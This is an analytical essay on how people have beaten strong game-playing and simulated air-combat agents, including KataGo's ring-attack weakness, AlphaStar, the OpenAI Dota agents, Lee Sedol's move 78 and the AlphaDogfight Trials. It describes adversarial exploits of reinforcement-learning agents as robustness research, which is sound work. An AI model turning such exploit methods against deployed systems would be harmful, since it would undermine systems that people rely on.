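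Early versions of KataGo had the same trouble with the Flying Dagger until its developers added positions from the sequence to its training. The transformer's training did not include those positions. Three games are too few to measure the program's strength, but Li's win shows that a person can exploit a known gap in an agent's training without training an adversary against it.

### Ke Jie's account

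Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017. In August 2026 he said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news item about the stream, he explained that people had used a very weak program against a strong one and then found that they could do the same themselves. In his account, the human plays chaotic moves, the program follows along, and the human gradually wears it down, even after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

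This is a player's statement rather than a test result, and the item gives no games, settings or win rates. The weak program and the nine stones closely resemble details in the work of Wang's team, so Ke may have been describing the ring attack rather than a new discovery.

If so, the attack is less chaotic than it looks. Pelrine's moves had a purpose, and he had to count liberties and keep his surrounding stones connected while he carried out the plan. Wang's team also tried several simple scripted attacks on the KataGo version with the passing rule, and none worked well. A player who just made strange moves would probably lose badly.

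Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug when they played. Other programs make similar errors, so AlphaGo plausibly had the weakness too, but this doesn't show that Ke could have exploited it under match conditions. Pelrine needed many attempts for some of his wins, and Ke had only three games.

### AlphaStar against people

People have found weaknesses in video-game agents without an adversarial policy to copy. In December 2018 AlphaStar played private matches against two professional StarCraft II players. It first beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) 5–0. TLO played Protoss, one of the game's three races, but normally used a different one. A week later AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), a higher-ranked Protoss specialist, 5–0.

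MaNa played AlphaStar again on 24 January 2019, during the broadcast in which DeepMind announced these results, and this time he won. He repeatedly flew a few units into AlphaStar's base and lifted them out when its army came back to defend. AlphaStar kept turning its strong army around instead of leaving a suitable defence behind, so it couldn't attack, and MaNa gained time to build an army that could beat it.

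Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, gives three possible reasons for the loss. First, AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map like a human player in the live game, whereas in the earlier games it could see everything visible to its units across the whole map at once. Second, this version had trained for half as long as the versions that beat MaNa in December, and agents with similarly short training had lost 94% of their training games against the December ones. Third, AlphaStar may always have had flaws that a good player could exploit, and MaNa had now found one.

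Korzekwa thinks the first two reasons mattered most, partly because AlphaStar seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. One game isn't enough evidence to separate the three reasons, and they can overlap, since an agent with less training may have more weaknesses for people to find.

The first ten games had given the professionals little opportunity to find such weaknesses. They faced a different agent in each of the 11 games, so neither could work out what an agent did badly after losing to it and then play it again. MaNa had to find a way to beat an agent he had never played during the game itself.

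AlphaStar's speed may also have hidden poor decisions. In its second game against MaNa, it averaged 180 actions a minute to his 270, but it was fastest in battle, while he was fastest when switching between groups of units without giving them orders. Korzekwa examined 15 recorded games between professionals and found nobody who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 useful actions a minute during combat. In each of its wins against MaNa, AlphaStar had a five-second burst at a rate of nearly 500 or more. An agent that controls its units this well can win battles that a person would lose from the same position, so it can make more strategic mistakes without losing the game.

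From July 2019, AlphaStar played on the public European ladder, which matches players of similar strength. Players could opt in to facing it, but they didn't know when they were playing it. DeepMind had restricted its speed and its view, and Korzekwa found no burst above 380 actions a minute in the recorded games examined.

Some opponents worked out afterwards that they had played AlphaStar, because it never assigned its units to the keyboard shortcuts that almost every strong player uses. The Dutch player Lowko beat an opponent that played this way, then noticed its odd behaviour in the recording. Other players shared games in which the suspected agent trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck, or kept using a failing strategy.

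From players' recordings and reports, Korzekwa estimated in September 2019 that the suspected AlphaStar accounts had won 90% to 95% of their early games and reached Grandmaster, the rank of the top 200 players in each region. He did not think their ratings were high enough to make them favourites in a rematch with TLO. Vinyals and colleagues later published official results showing that the final AlphaStar reached Grandmaster with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated players.

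Most of these opponents played AlphaStar once, without knowing what it was. A player who noticed AlphaStar blocking itself in could not play 20 more games against it to learn how to make that happen again.

### Dota 2 and chess

OpenAI gave the public more chances to experiment. Dota 2 is normally played by two teams of five, each defending a base, but OpenAI's first agent for the game, in 2017, played a simplified one-against-one version. That August, it beat the professional Danil Ishutin, known as Dendi, 2–0 on stage. OpenAI's account, *More on Dota 2* (2017), also describes how people beat the agent.

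A few days before the stage match, a professional called Pajkatt won one of his three games against the agent by buying an unusual item early. OpenAI responded by adding the item to the agent's training. Other players later found a stranger method. Each side in Dota 2 has a stream of computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, which normally march towards the enemy and fight the enemy's creeps. A player could get the agent's creeps to give chase as soon as they appeared, then lead dozens of them around the map. The agent failed to respond effectively and eventually lost its defensive tower to the player's own creeps.

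Two other methods were closer to ordinary play. One was to buy items that made the player faster than the agent at the start, use that speed to get an early kill, and build on the lead to get the second kill needed to win. The other was to land several difficult attacks in quick succession before the agent grew stronger, which only very skilled players could do.

OpenAI's later agent, OpenAI Five, controlled a whole team. After it beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days in an event called Arena. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 teams.

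The win rate is slightly inflated because OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that humans abandoned as wins for its agent. Without them, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. Many people who left were probably losing, so the true figure is likely between 99.0% and 99.4%.

Thirteen of the 42 losses were to teams that had already beaten OpenAI Five at least once. Those teams may have found a weakness they could use again, or they may just have been very good, and the totals don't show which.

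Chess players used similar methods long before anyone trained an agent by self-play. In 1978 the Scottish master David Levy won a match against the program Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½, mainly by playing quiet moves and waiting for it to make mistakes, an approach he called doing nothing but doing it well. Garry Kasparov won one game of his drawn four-game match against X3D Fritz in 2003 by locking the pawns together. The program shuffled its pieces while he prepared an attack beyond the reach of its search. In a fast game against Rybka in 2008, Hikaru Nakamura blocked the position and then moved his pieces back and forth. Rybka's evaluation favored its own side, so it made damaging pawn moves to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule, and Nakamura won after 271 moves. These programs used evaluation rules written by people instead of learned ones, but a patient opponent could still steer them into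 positions they evaluated badly.

### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

KataGo's losses to a strong amateur started an argument about whether to call it superhuman. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* presents KataGo's flaws as a reason for doubt, while Gleave and colleagues, who helped find those flaws, still use the word. The post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues against using it. Its author originally titled the post *Go has been un-solved*, but changed the title after readers objected that a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known.

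The author argues that if strong human players can consistently beat the best programs, those programs are not better than all humans at Go. The author concludes that people should talk about Go more as they talk about StarCraft, where agents are impressive but still lose to people. KataGo's settings don't explain its loss to Pelrine, who beat it when it was using 100,000 visits, far more than it needs to outplay the best humans in normal games.

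One commenter replied that this gives people too much credit, because a program found the exploit and people only carried it out. Training that program took a substantial fraction of the computing used to train KataGo. The commenter imagined someone training a program to find a flaw in Magnus Carlsen's chess by querying a perfect simulator of him millions of times, then using the flaw to beat him. It would be debatable whether the person or the program had beaten Carlsen.

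The author answered that chess players already prepare with computers. If a computer finds a strong reply to one of Carlsen's favourite openings, a player who beats him with it gets the win, just as if they had learned it from a friend or a book.

The author also argued that a player can't memorise a complete set of winning moves for a game as large as Go or chess, so the computer has to provide something more general, such as a tactic or strategy, that the player applies to new positions. People learn from human teachers in the same way. But if the computer found two opening moves that would make Carlsen have a stroke, nobody would say that a person who played them had beaten him at chess.

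Pelrine's wins look much more like using a strategy than like the stroke example. He had to adapt the plan to each game, and he failed many times when he didn't fully understand an attack. The commenter is right that a program discovered the attack, but that objection doesn't apply to MaNa's win or to the tricks against OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent, which people found themselves.

A different objection is that a frozen agent faces a harder test than a person does. Another commenter expected Carlsen to have an answer ready for anyone who refuted his opening. A human professional who lost a ring of stones would be more careful in the next game, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that people can easily explain the defence to a beginner. JBXKata005 couldn't learn between games, and it lost 14 out of 15. The contest was unequal, but the result isn't misleading, because this is a real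 limitation that anyone who relies on a frozen agent has to accept.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "superhuman" to mean both that KataGo would beat any person who plays normal Go against it on even terms and that no person can beat it. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other. The first is true, but the second is false because an amateur who knows about the rings can beat KataGo repeatedly.

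*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes a third standard, human robustness, which an agent meets if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not. This standard doesn't depend on who found the exploit or whether a person can carry it out. KataGo fails it whenever it doesn't defend a ring of stones that a beginner would have saved.

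## When people win by exceptional play

Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 without capturing a ring of stones or exploiting any other known flaw. He had a large head start, and KataGo gained on him in every game. Judging either player by his wins therefore requires knowing how large the head start was and how much of it he kept.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin played Black, placed two stones before KataGo's first move, and gave it half a point instead of the usual 7.5. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse estimates this advantage at 18 to 18.5 points.

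Shin also had much more time than KataGo. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, he had five hours for each game and 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a page from a Go school, says these terms were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances. Earlier results suggested that the terms still favoured KataGo. Morse says FineArt, a Go program from the Chinese company Tencent, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who take two stones. Those professionals get only a minute a move, so the comparison isn't exact. 观察者网, citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, also reports that most people in the Go world expected Shin to lose the match and would have counted a single win as a success.

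Shin lost the first game badly. On its second turn, KataGo approached one of his corners from three spaces away, which is a strange move. He thought it was choosing moves to exploit him instead of the best moves, and he played too defensively. Once his position was worse than he wanted, he felt he had to attack, so he went into the centre and lost the fight there.

For the second game, Shin chose the Flying Dagger, the corner sequence that the vision transformer program had misplayed against Ryan Li. KataGo knew the sequence, but Shin wanted it because it fills a large part of the board with moves he had memorised, leaving less open board where a stronger player could catch up.

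Morse's account of the two players' strengths helps to explain why this was a good plan. He thinks Shin was better than KataGo at working out sequences of moves in this match, but KataGo was better at judging the resulting positions. Shin might see two ways to play, each leaving him about eight points ahead, and have no reliable way to tell which was better. A finished corner is easier to judge because a player can count its points.

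Despite his plan, Shin got into trouble when KataGo attacked in the middle of the game. He said afterwards that for a time he had thought he was losing. He survived the fight, made no serious mistakes in the endgame and won by 4.5 points after almost five hours.

In the third game, Shin avoided large fights, then attacked at move 80. He built a strong position from the top of the board into the centre and turned it into territory, winning by 11.5 points in 221 moves (강, 2026, *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*).

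If the head start was worth 18.5 points, Shin gave back 14 of them in the second game and 7 in the third. In the third game, he lost an average of about 0.06 points a move over 110 or so moves. Morse says most such losses are too small to call mistakes, and that Shin accepted some of them deliberately, giving up part of his lead to make the rest of the game simpler.

Morse doesn't believe that a head start of only 7 points, about what Black gets by moving first without compensating White, would have been enough for Shin. A player with an 18-point head start can give up two or three points to close off a dangerous area. A player with 7 has to fight for some of the same areas, and Shin lost the first game by fighting.

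### Whether he used an exploit

Some coverage made the result sound like a win on even terms. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves the handicap out of its headline, and its opening lines call Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had already beaten it in even games with the ring attack. The Korean newspaper report *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) more carefully calls Shin the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, though with two stones. *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026) had already announced the handicap on 1 July.

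Morse is sure that the ring attack and related attacks played no part in the match, and the course of the games supports him. In a ring attack, KataGo loses the ring while it still evaluates its position as winning. Against Shin, it was behind from the start, and Morse says it was still losing throughout the fight in the second game. Shin won by keeping part of a lead that KataGo's evaluation also showed, and neither win depended on capturing a huge group that KataGo had wrongly evaluated as safe.

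His plan would also have made sense against a person, because any player with a big lead benefits from simplifying the game. The ring attack only makes sense against an opponent who won't defend the ring.

Shin did benefit from knowing his opponent. Anyone can download KataGo, and Morse says Shin had memorised its answers in the Flying Dagger before the match. KataGo's search evaluates moves and positions, so it can't allow for an opponent who has studied a complicated sequence for years. But knowing the sequence only helped Shin keep his lead, and he still had to play the rest of the game.

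KataGo's settings probably helped him more. The program has a handicap mode, which makes it play more aggressively against weaker opponents, and Morse understands that the organisers turned this down. He isn't certain they did so for the first game, because the strange early move is the kind he would expect from the handicap mode and would be extremely unlikely without it. He thinks KataGo might have won the second game with the mode on. The sponsors hope to hold a match every year, and in the next one they may switch on the handicap mode and let KataGo calculate during Shin's turns.

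### Why a perfect opponent is the wrong assumption

Shin's chance of winning the third game was estimated at 99% before KataGo had made a move, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Yet professionals with the same two stones lose about nine games in ten to FineArt. These figures can both be right because the estimate is for a player about as strong as KataGo, not for a human. A Go program learns to estimate winning chances from games between players of about its own strength, and a player as good as KataGo would almost never lose an 18-point lead to it.

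This matters for how a program plays when it is behind. Suppose that an engine can choose between two moves, and a perfect opponent would beat it after either one. The first move simplifies the position, and a human opponent has a 2% chance of going wrong. The second keeps the position complicated and gives the human a 15% chance of going wrong, but the engine evaluates it as slightly worse. An engine that expects perfect replies will simplify. If it faces ten such choices in a game, and one human error is enough to save it, its chances of being saved are

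$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 18\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.85^{10}\approx 80\%$$

The engine that always simplifies has lost most of its chances to win without making any move it evaluates as a mistake. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much small differences add up over a long game.

Chess shows the effect of a head start clearly because the handicap is often a missing piece. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's best players, lost a four-game match to the engine Komodo by 2½ to 1½, although he had a modest advantage in every game, such as an extra pawn. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon started with an extra knight and beat Komodo 5–1. Smerdon was much weaker than Nakamura, so the extra knight made up for a great deal of skill.

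Some of that advantage may arise because an engine built for normal chess gets little practice at starting without a knight, while its human opponent can develop pieces and offer trades much as usual. An engine trained for those odds could therefore probably do better than ordinary engines have done in handicap matches. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by self-play, have since trained networks specifically to start with a piece missing.

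KataGo's handicap mode deals with the same problem. According to Morse, the developers trained KataGo on games in which one side could search more than the other before each move. The side with more search learned to make threats that the weaker side would struggle to work out, even if a player of equal strength could refute them. In handicap games, KataGo can then play as though it had the extra search. This works on the same principle as Adversarial MCTS, but with a much cruder model of the opponent.

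Morse also believes that KataGo is close to perfect play. He is fairly confident that a perfect player would gain no more than about 14 points on it over a whole game, and thinks the true figure may be nearer 7. KataGo's 83.5-point loss in the ring game that Pelrine analysed doesn't contradict this estimate, which assumes a perfect player who doesn't know what KataGo gets wrong. Such a player would have no reason to build a ring around apparently dead stones, since a sensible opponent would defend. The estimate could be about right for normal play and still be a poor guide to KataGo's exploitability.

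It is also based mostly on games between strong programs, which tend to be extremely close. Programs that share the same misjudgements can play close games even when none of them plays near-perfectly.

### Lee Sedol's fourth game

Shin needed a head start, but Lee Sedol had won a game on even terms ten years earlier. Lee, a Korean professional with 18 international titles, played five games against AlphaGo in March 2016 and lost the first three. In Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he recalls that AlphaGo had none of the rhythm he was used to in an opponent. He won the fourth game, which is still the only formal game a professional has won against AlphaGo.

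Lee was White and seemed to be losing when, at move 78, he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said on the day that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply at move 79, when its value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning. The estimate collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo then made several moves that looked senseless even to amateurs, and it resigned after move 180.

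DeepMind later found that AlphaGo had estimated the probability of a human playing move 78 at about one in 10,000. This figure came from a network trained to predict human moves. A terrible move can have an equally low probability, so the figure doesn't measure how brilliant the move was, though people often repeat it as if it did.

The figure does help to explain why AlphaGo was unprepared. Its search, like KataGo's, added a bonus to each move in proportion to its predicted probability. With KataGo's formula, after 10,000 visits to a position, a move that the search has never tried gets a bonus of

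$$1.1\times 0.0001\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.011$$

A move with a predicted probability of 10% would get a bonus of 11, a thousand times the wedge's. AlphaGo used a larger constant than 1.1, but the ratio between the two bonuses would be the same. The search would therefore have spent very little time on the wedge before Lee played it.

That doesn't explain AlphaGo's reply, though. Once the stone was on the board, AlphaGo no longer had to predict it and could use its whole search to look for a reply. It still chose a losing move and didn't detect the damage for another eight moves. KataGo is similarly slow to detect that it has lost a ring.

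Lee's win took exceptional play, even though AlphaGo did have a weakness. In a bad position and with little time left, he found move 78, which hardly anyone else would have considered, and he then had to win the game. Later analysis found replies that would have kept AlphaGo ahead, but a move can be brilliant even if it has a good reply, and strong human players lose to such moves too. When Lee retired in 2019, he modestly attributed the win to a bug in the program.

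The ring attack is a method for getting from an empty board to a position that KataGo misjudges. Lee had no such method against AlphaGo and had reached a single misjudged position by playing as well as he could. AlphaGo wasn't learning between games, so the weakness was presumably still there for the fifth game, but Lee couldn't exploit it again and lost.

### Ataraxos and the Stratego champion

Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, had a better opportunity than Lee to look for a weakness because he played 20 games against the program Ataraxos. In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces are but learn what a piece is only when it fights.

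Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Counting draws as half, it scored 85%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 300 points. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the developers' archive of the games, calls the margin unprecedented at the top level of human play. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the program as "vastly superhuman" and puts the cost of the work at a few thousand dollars. Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026) reports that the result appeared in *Nature*.

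Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself. A second network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are from how they have moved. Before each move, Ataraxos uses these estimates to generate plausible arrangements of the pieces and plays out its options from them. According to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), the developers tried to stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies by letting the program change its strategy a lot early in training and less later on.

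According to the archive, Ataraxos played a fixed strategy throughout the series. Niemeijer knew this, so he could test it for weaknesses and repeat anything that worked. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered the fixed strategy a large handicap for the program. The series also lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to study the earlier games, a chance AlphaStar's professional opponents did not have.

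He doesn't seem to have found a weakness he could exploit reliably, since a player with a repeatable trick should win more than once in 20 games. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games at the 2025 world championship against players who chose to challenge it.

This is good evidence that Ataraxos has no weakness as easy to exploit as the first Dota 2 agent's trouble with creeps, but much weaker evidence that its exploitability is low. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, Niemeijer averaged −0.7 points a game, while a best response would average at least 0. His play was therefore far from a best response, and we can't tell from his results how much a best response would win.

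Weaknesses are also harder for a person to find in Stratego than in Go. A Stratego program with a fixed strategy can still randomize where it hides its pieces and when it bluffs. To exploit it, a human opponent may have to notice that it bluffs slightly too often in some kinds of position, and 20 games provide few examples of any one kind. A stronger test of Ataraxos would be to train an adversary against the frozen program, as Ding's team did with its Street Fighter agents.

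Hidden information can also let people beat a better player without finding any weakness. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online war game in which players can see only part of the map. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those players still won 26% and 36% of their games against it. A professional who won that often against KataGo from an even start would almost certainly be using an exploit, but in Generals.io a good guess about where the enemy is can be enough to win.

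## Simulated air combat

The best-documented match between a trained air-combat agent and a person took place on 20 August 2020. An agent built by Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot. A dogfight is a fight between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. The agent knew exactly where its opponent was at every moment.

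The match was the last event of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe how their team at Johns Hopkins University built the simulation and a set of practice opponents. The simplest opponent flew straight and level at a fixed speed. Others followed scripted tactics, such as slowing sharply when an enemy closed in from behind. The most advanced had learned by self-play.

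Eight teams, including a university institute and the defence company Lockheed Martin, entered agents. The agents fought the practice opponents in November 2019 and January 2020, and each other in May 2020. In the August final, Heron's agent beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4 over 20 fights, then fought the pilot.

### A cone instead of a gun

The simulated aircraft had no guns. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, an account of Lockheed's entry, give the rules. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and within one degree of the direction its nose was pointing. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

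$$\frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

A hit from 1,000 feet did damage at twice the rate of a hit from 2,000 feet. Aiming was hard because the cone was only about 70 feet across at 2,000 feet. An aircraft lost when it ran out of health or dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, known as the hard deck. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

Heron trained its agent with proximal policy optimisation, the method Gleave's team used for its simulated robots. The reward depended mainly on the distance to the opponent and how closely the agent's aircraft pointed at it. According to *DARPA*, Aviation Week magazine's report on the match, the agent trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft.

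The magazine also says that training involved billions of dogfights, but this is almost certainly a misunderstanding. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, says the four billion figure refers to time steps, which he thinks were a tenth of a second long. He puts the agent's total flying time at 31 years, which is enough for a billion dogfights only if each lasted about a second.

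The agent's best-known tactic was to fly straight at its opponent and shoot on the first pass. Heron hadn't taught it to do this. Darcey thinks the tactic emerged because the agents in the league became so good at conventional manoeuvres that their fights often ended in draws, and the ones that won more often had learned to shoot head-on.

Lockheed's agent was vulnerable to this tactic, probably because of its training. For much of that training, its developers gave the aircraft ten times the normal health so that fights would last longer and provide more practice in firing positions. Pope and colleagues suspect this taught the agent to put future position ahead of immediate damage. In the final, when the two aircraft came within about 800 feet, it tended to stop attacking and manoeuvre for a better position in the next exchange. With normal health, it usually didn't survive long enough to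 use that position, though it generally gained the upper hand when it did survive the first exchange.

### How much the conditions helped

The pilot, known only by his call sign, Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. Lockheed's agent, which had lost heavily to Heron's, also beat a graduate of this course 5–0. An agent therefore didn't need Heron's exceptional aim to beat a very good pilot under these rules.

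The agents' biggest advantage was probably information. The simulator gave them the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft without sensor errors. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset that showed an arrow towards the opponent when it was out of view and flashed red when he was taking damage. This was more help than a real cockpit gives, but he still had to turn what he saw into precise control movements.

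Replacing the gun with a cone also helped the agents, because they only had to aim steadily and didn't have to learn when to fire. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, says learning that would have been difficult because training provides so few examples. He credits much of his agent's success to smooth flying. It adjusted the controls about ten times a second, while many of its rivals seemed to do so 50 times a second. When it and a rival flew at each other, both doing damage, Heron's agent kept its target inside the cone slightly longer.

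The lack of physical strain, by contrast, helped the pilot. The Next Web (2020) reports that he reached 9 g in the last fight. In a real aircraft he would have felt nine times his normal weight, but he was sitting in a chair. An agent doesn't tire in a simulator or a real aircraft, so a more realistic test would have made the pilot's task harder.

The effect of the missing safety rules is harder to assess. In training, pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take shots from nearly head-on. The simulation did not apply these rules, and DARPA's programme manager, Dan Javorsek, said both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger said that years of following the rules had made him uncomfortable with close passes and head-on shots, and that the agent exploited this.

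These rules wouldn't apply in a real battle, so the pilot's habit of following them was a real weakness that the agent exploited. He was like a trained agent facing a tactic that its training had excluded. But Heron's agent hadn't trained against him or looked for his weaknesses, and it used the same tactic against other programs.

Darcey readily accepts that the agent had a great advantage, and says the aim was to show that people should take the technology seriously. Javorsek said the agent might also have benefited from "some weird digital artifact" of the simulation. The 5–0 score is good evidence that the agent was better at this simulated contest, though five fights are too few to show by how much. The score is much weaker evidence that the agent would be better in real air combat.

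### The fifth fight

The organisers didn't allow agents to learn during the event, but the pilot, Banger, could change his tactics between fights. After four losses, he said the standard things fighter pilots do weren't working. He planned to stay closer to the agent and keep away from its nose.

The fifth fight lasted longer than the others. DeMay and colleagues write that the human pilot survived the first passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane in which the two aircraft were turning. He then took the fight lower, and for a moment the agent couldn't get its nose down far enough to hit him. Within seconds it was behind him, and it shot him down from just under 3,000 feet away.

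Descending was promising because Heron's agents had once flown badly at low altitude. Bell told Aviation Week that in earlier trials the agents had gone through the hard deck in almost half of defensive situations. An opponent who could put such an agent on the defensive would have won nearly half the time without hitting it. Heron made eliminating these crashes its main goal for the August event, where its agent didn't crash.

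Bell believes the pilot, Banger, was trying to exploit the old fault. That is plausible, since people knew about the crashes. The Center for Public Integrity reports that one of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day. But the plan Banger described before the fight didn't mention altitude, so he may have been looking for anything that worked.

It is also unclear how severely he tested the repair. Aviation Week says he took the fight down to the hard deck, while The Next Web says he descended to 13,000 feet, 12,000 feet above it. If the second account is right, the agent still had plenty of room. He also made only one attempt, so even if he reached the hard deck, a fault whose rate had fallen from 50% to 10% would probably not have appeared.

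Heron's developers had found this fault without an opponent searching for it. A crash ends the fight and counts as a loss, so it appears in the training results, and each one pushes the agent to fly higher. KataGo's misjudgement of rings produced no such signal because rings hardly ever came up in self-play.

Bell doesn't describe the repair in detail, but Pope and colleagues explain how Lockheed dealt with the same problem. At a height of $h$ feet, their agent received the penalty

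$$-4\left[1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-(h-1300)/20}}\right]$$

The penalty is negligible at 1,400 feet, −2 at 1,300 feet and almost −4 by 1,200 feet, so the agent learns to pull up well before it reaches the limit. The developers also shifted a quarter of the training starts towards low altitude, which gave the agent practice in the situations where it was most likely to crash.

The version they entered never crashed in 300 test fights, while its opponents, other agents from the same project, crashed eight times. None of these opponents had trained specifically to force it into the ground.

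### Exploiting the safeguard

A rule that prevents crashes can create a new weakness for an opponent to exploit. Similarly, the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early made it play badly in some standoffs. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (Han, Cheng and Lv, 2024) describes an agent trained against a scripted opponent in a simulation of two F-16s. The agent chose one of eight standard manoeuvres every second.

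The scripted opponent had three optional rules. A protection rule made it climb whenever it fell below 1,000 metres and fly straight if it became too slow. An escape rule made it loop or dive away when an enemy was getting behind it. The third rule let it descend to gain speed as it approached a target.

The agent learned to use the protection rule against the opponent, a tactic that Han and colleagues call "Dive and Chase". The agent repeatedly descended, and the opponent followed. Once the opponent fell below 1,000 metres, the rule made it climb, which let the agent get behind it. Banger's descent had the same general purpose, but he faced an agent that could fight at low altitude without following a fixed rule.

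The opponent used all three rules during training. The researchers tested the best of their ten trained agents against every combination of rules, using 400 random starting positions. The third rule changed the agent's win rate by at most one percentage point, so the table omits it.

| Opponent's rules | Agent wins | Agent loses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection and escape | 85.5% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
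| Protection only | 70.75% | 15.25% | 14.0% |
| Escape only | 56.5% | 30.5% | 13.0% |
| Neither | 54.0% | 30.5% | 15.5% |

Removing the opponent's protection rule at least doubled the agent's losses, even though the opponent should have been easier to beat with nothing to stop it from flying into the ground. The agent had learned to beat a particular opponent, and part of its method depended on the rule making that opponent climb.

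The agent still won more often than it lost against each of the eight versions, the most successful of which won 31.5% of its fights. But these were simplified forms of an opponent the agent already knew, and none had been trained to beat it. An adversarial policy would probably win much more often.

*Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) tests seven ways of training agents that fight with missiles and countermeasures. Agents trained in all seven ways won less often against an opponent with a learned policy than in the easiest setting, by 18 to 24 percentage points. The best method's win rate fell from about 95% to 77%. The drop doesn't show that the agents had a specific weakness, because a learned opponent may simply fight better.

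Training against fixed opponents remains common. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) trained agents to fight two against two at distances of 20 to 60 nautical miles. They warn that the agents may have overfit because their opponents couldn't adapt. Brazilian fighter pilots recognised familiar tactics in recordings of the fights, such as the two aircraft supporting each other, but the pilots didn't fly against the agents. The simulation also kept all the aircraft at a constant altitude, so it couldn't have revealed a fault like the one Heron repaired.

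### An AI-flown F-16 against a pilot

DARPA and the Air Force moved from simulation to real aircraft in December 2022, using a modified F-16 called the X-62A VISTA. In September 2023, the AI-flown X-62A spent two weeks in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Defense News (2024) reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour, and that some fights began with the X-62A at a disadvantage. Two pilots sat in its cockpit in case something went wrong but never had to take over.

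Officials announced the flights in April 2024 but refused to say who had won because the results were classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. They said the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, where the agents could turn hard enough to break a real aircraft. The developers added structural limits before the live flights.

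The only public hint of a result came from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who flew in the X-62A in May 2024. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024), he described 10 or 12 test situations in which three versions of the agent faced a pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience. He called the contest "roughly an even fight" and thought the agents would have done better against a less experienced pilot.

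An even fight is very different from a 5–0 result. The structural limits and the difficulty of flying a real aircraft could explain much of the difference, but so could a different agent or a better pilot. Kendall also gave an impression rather than a score, and he strongly supported the programme.

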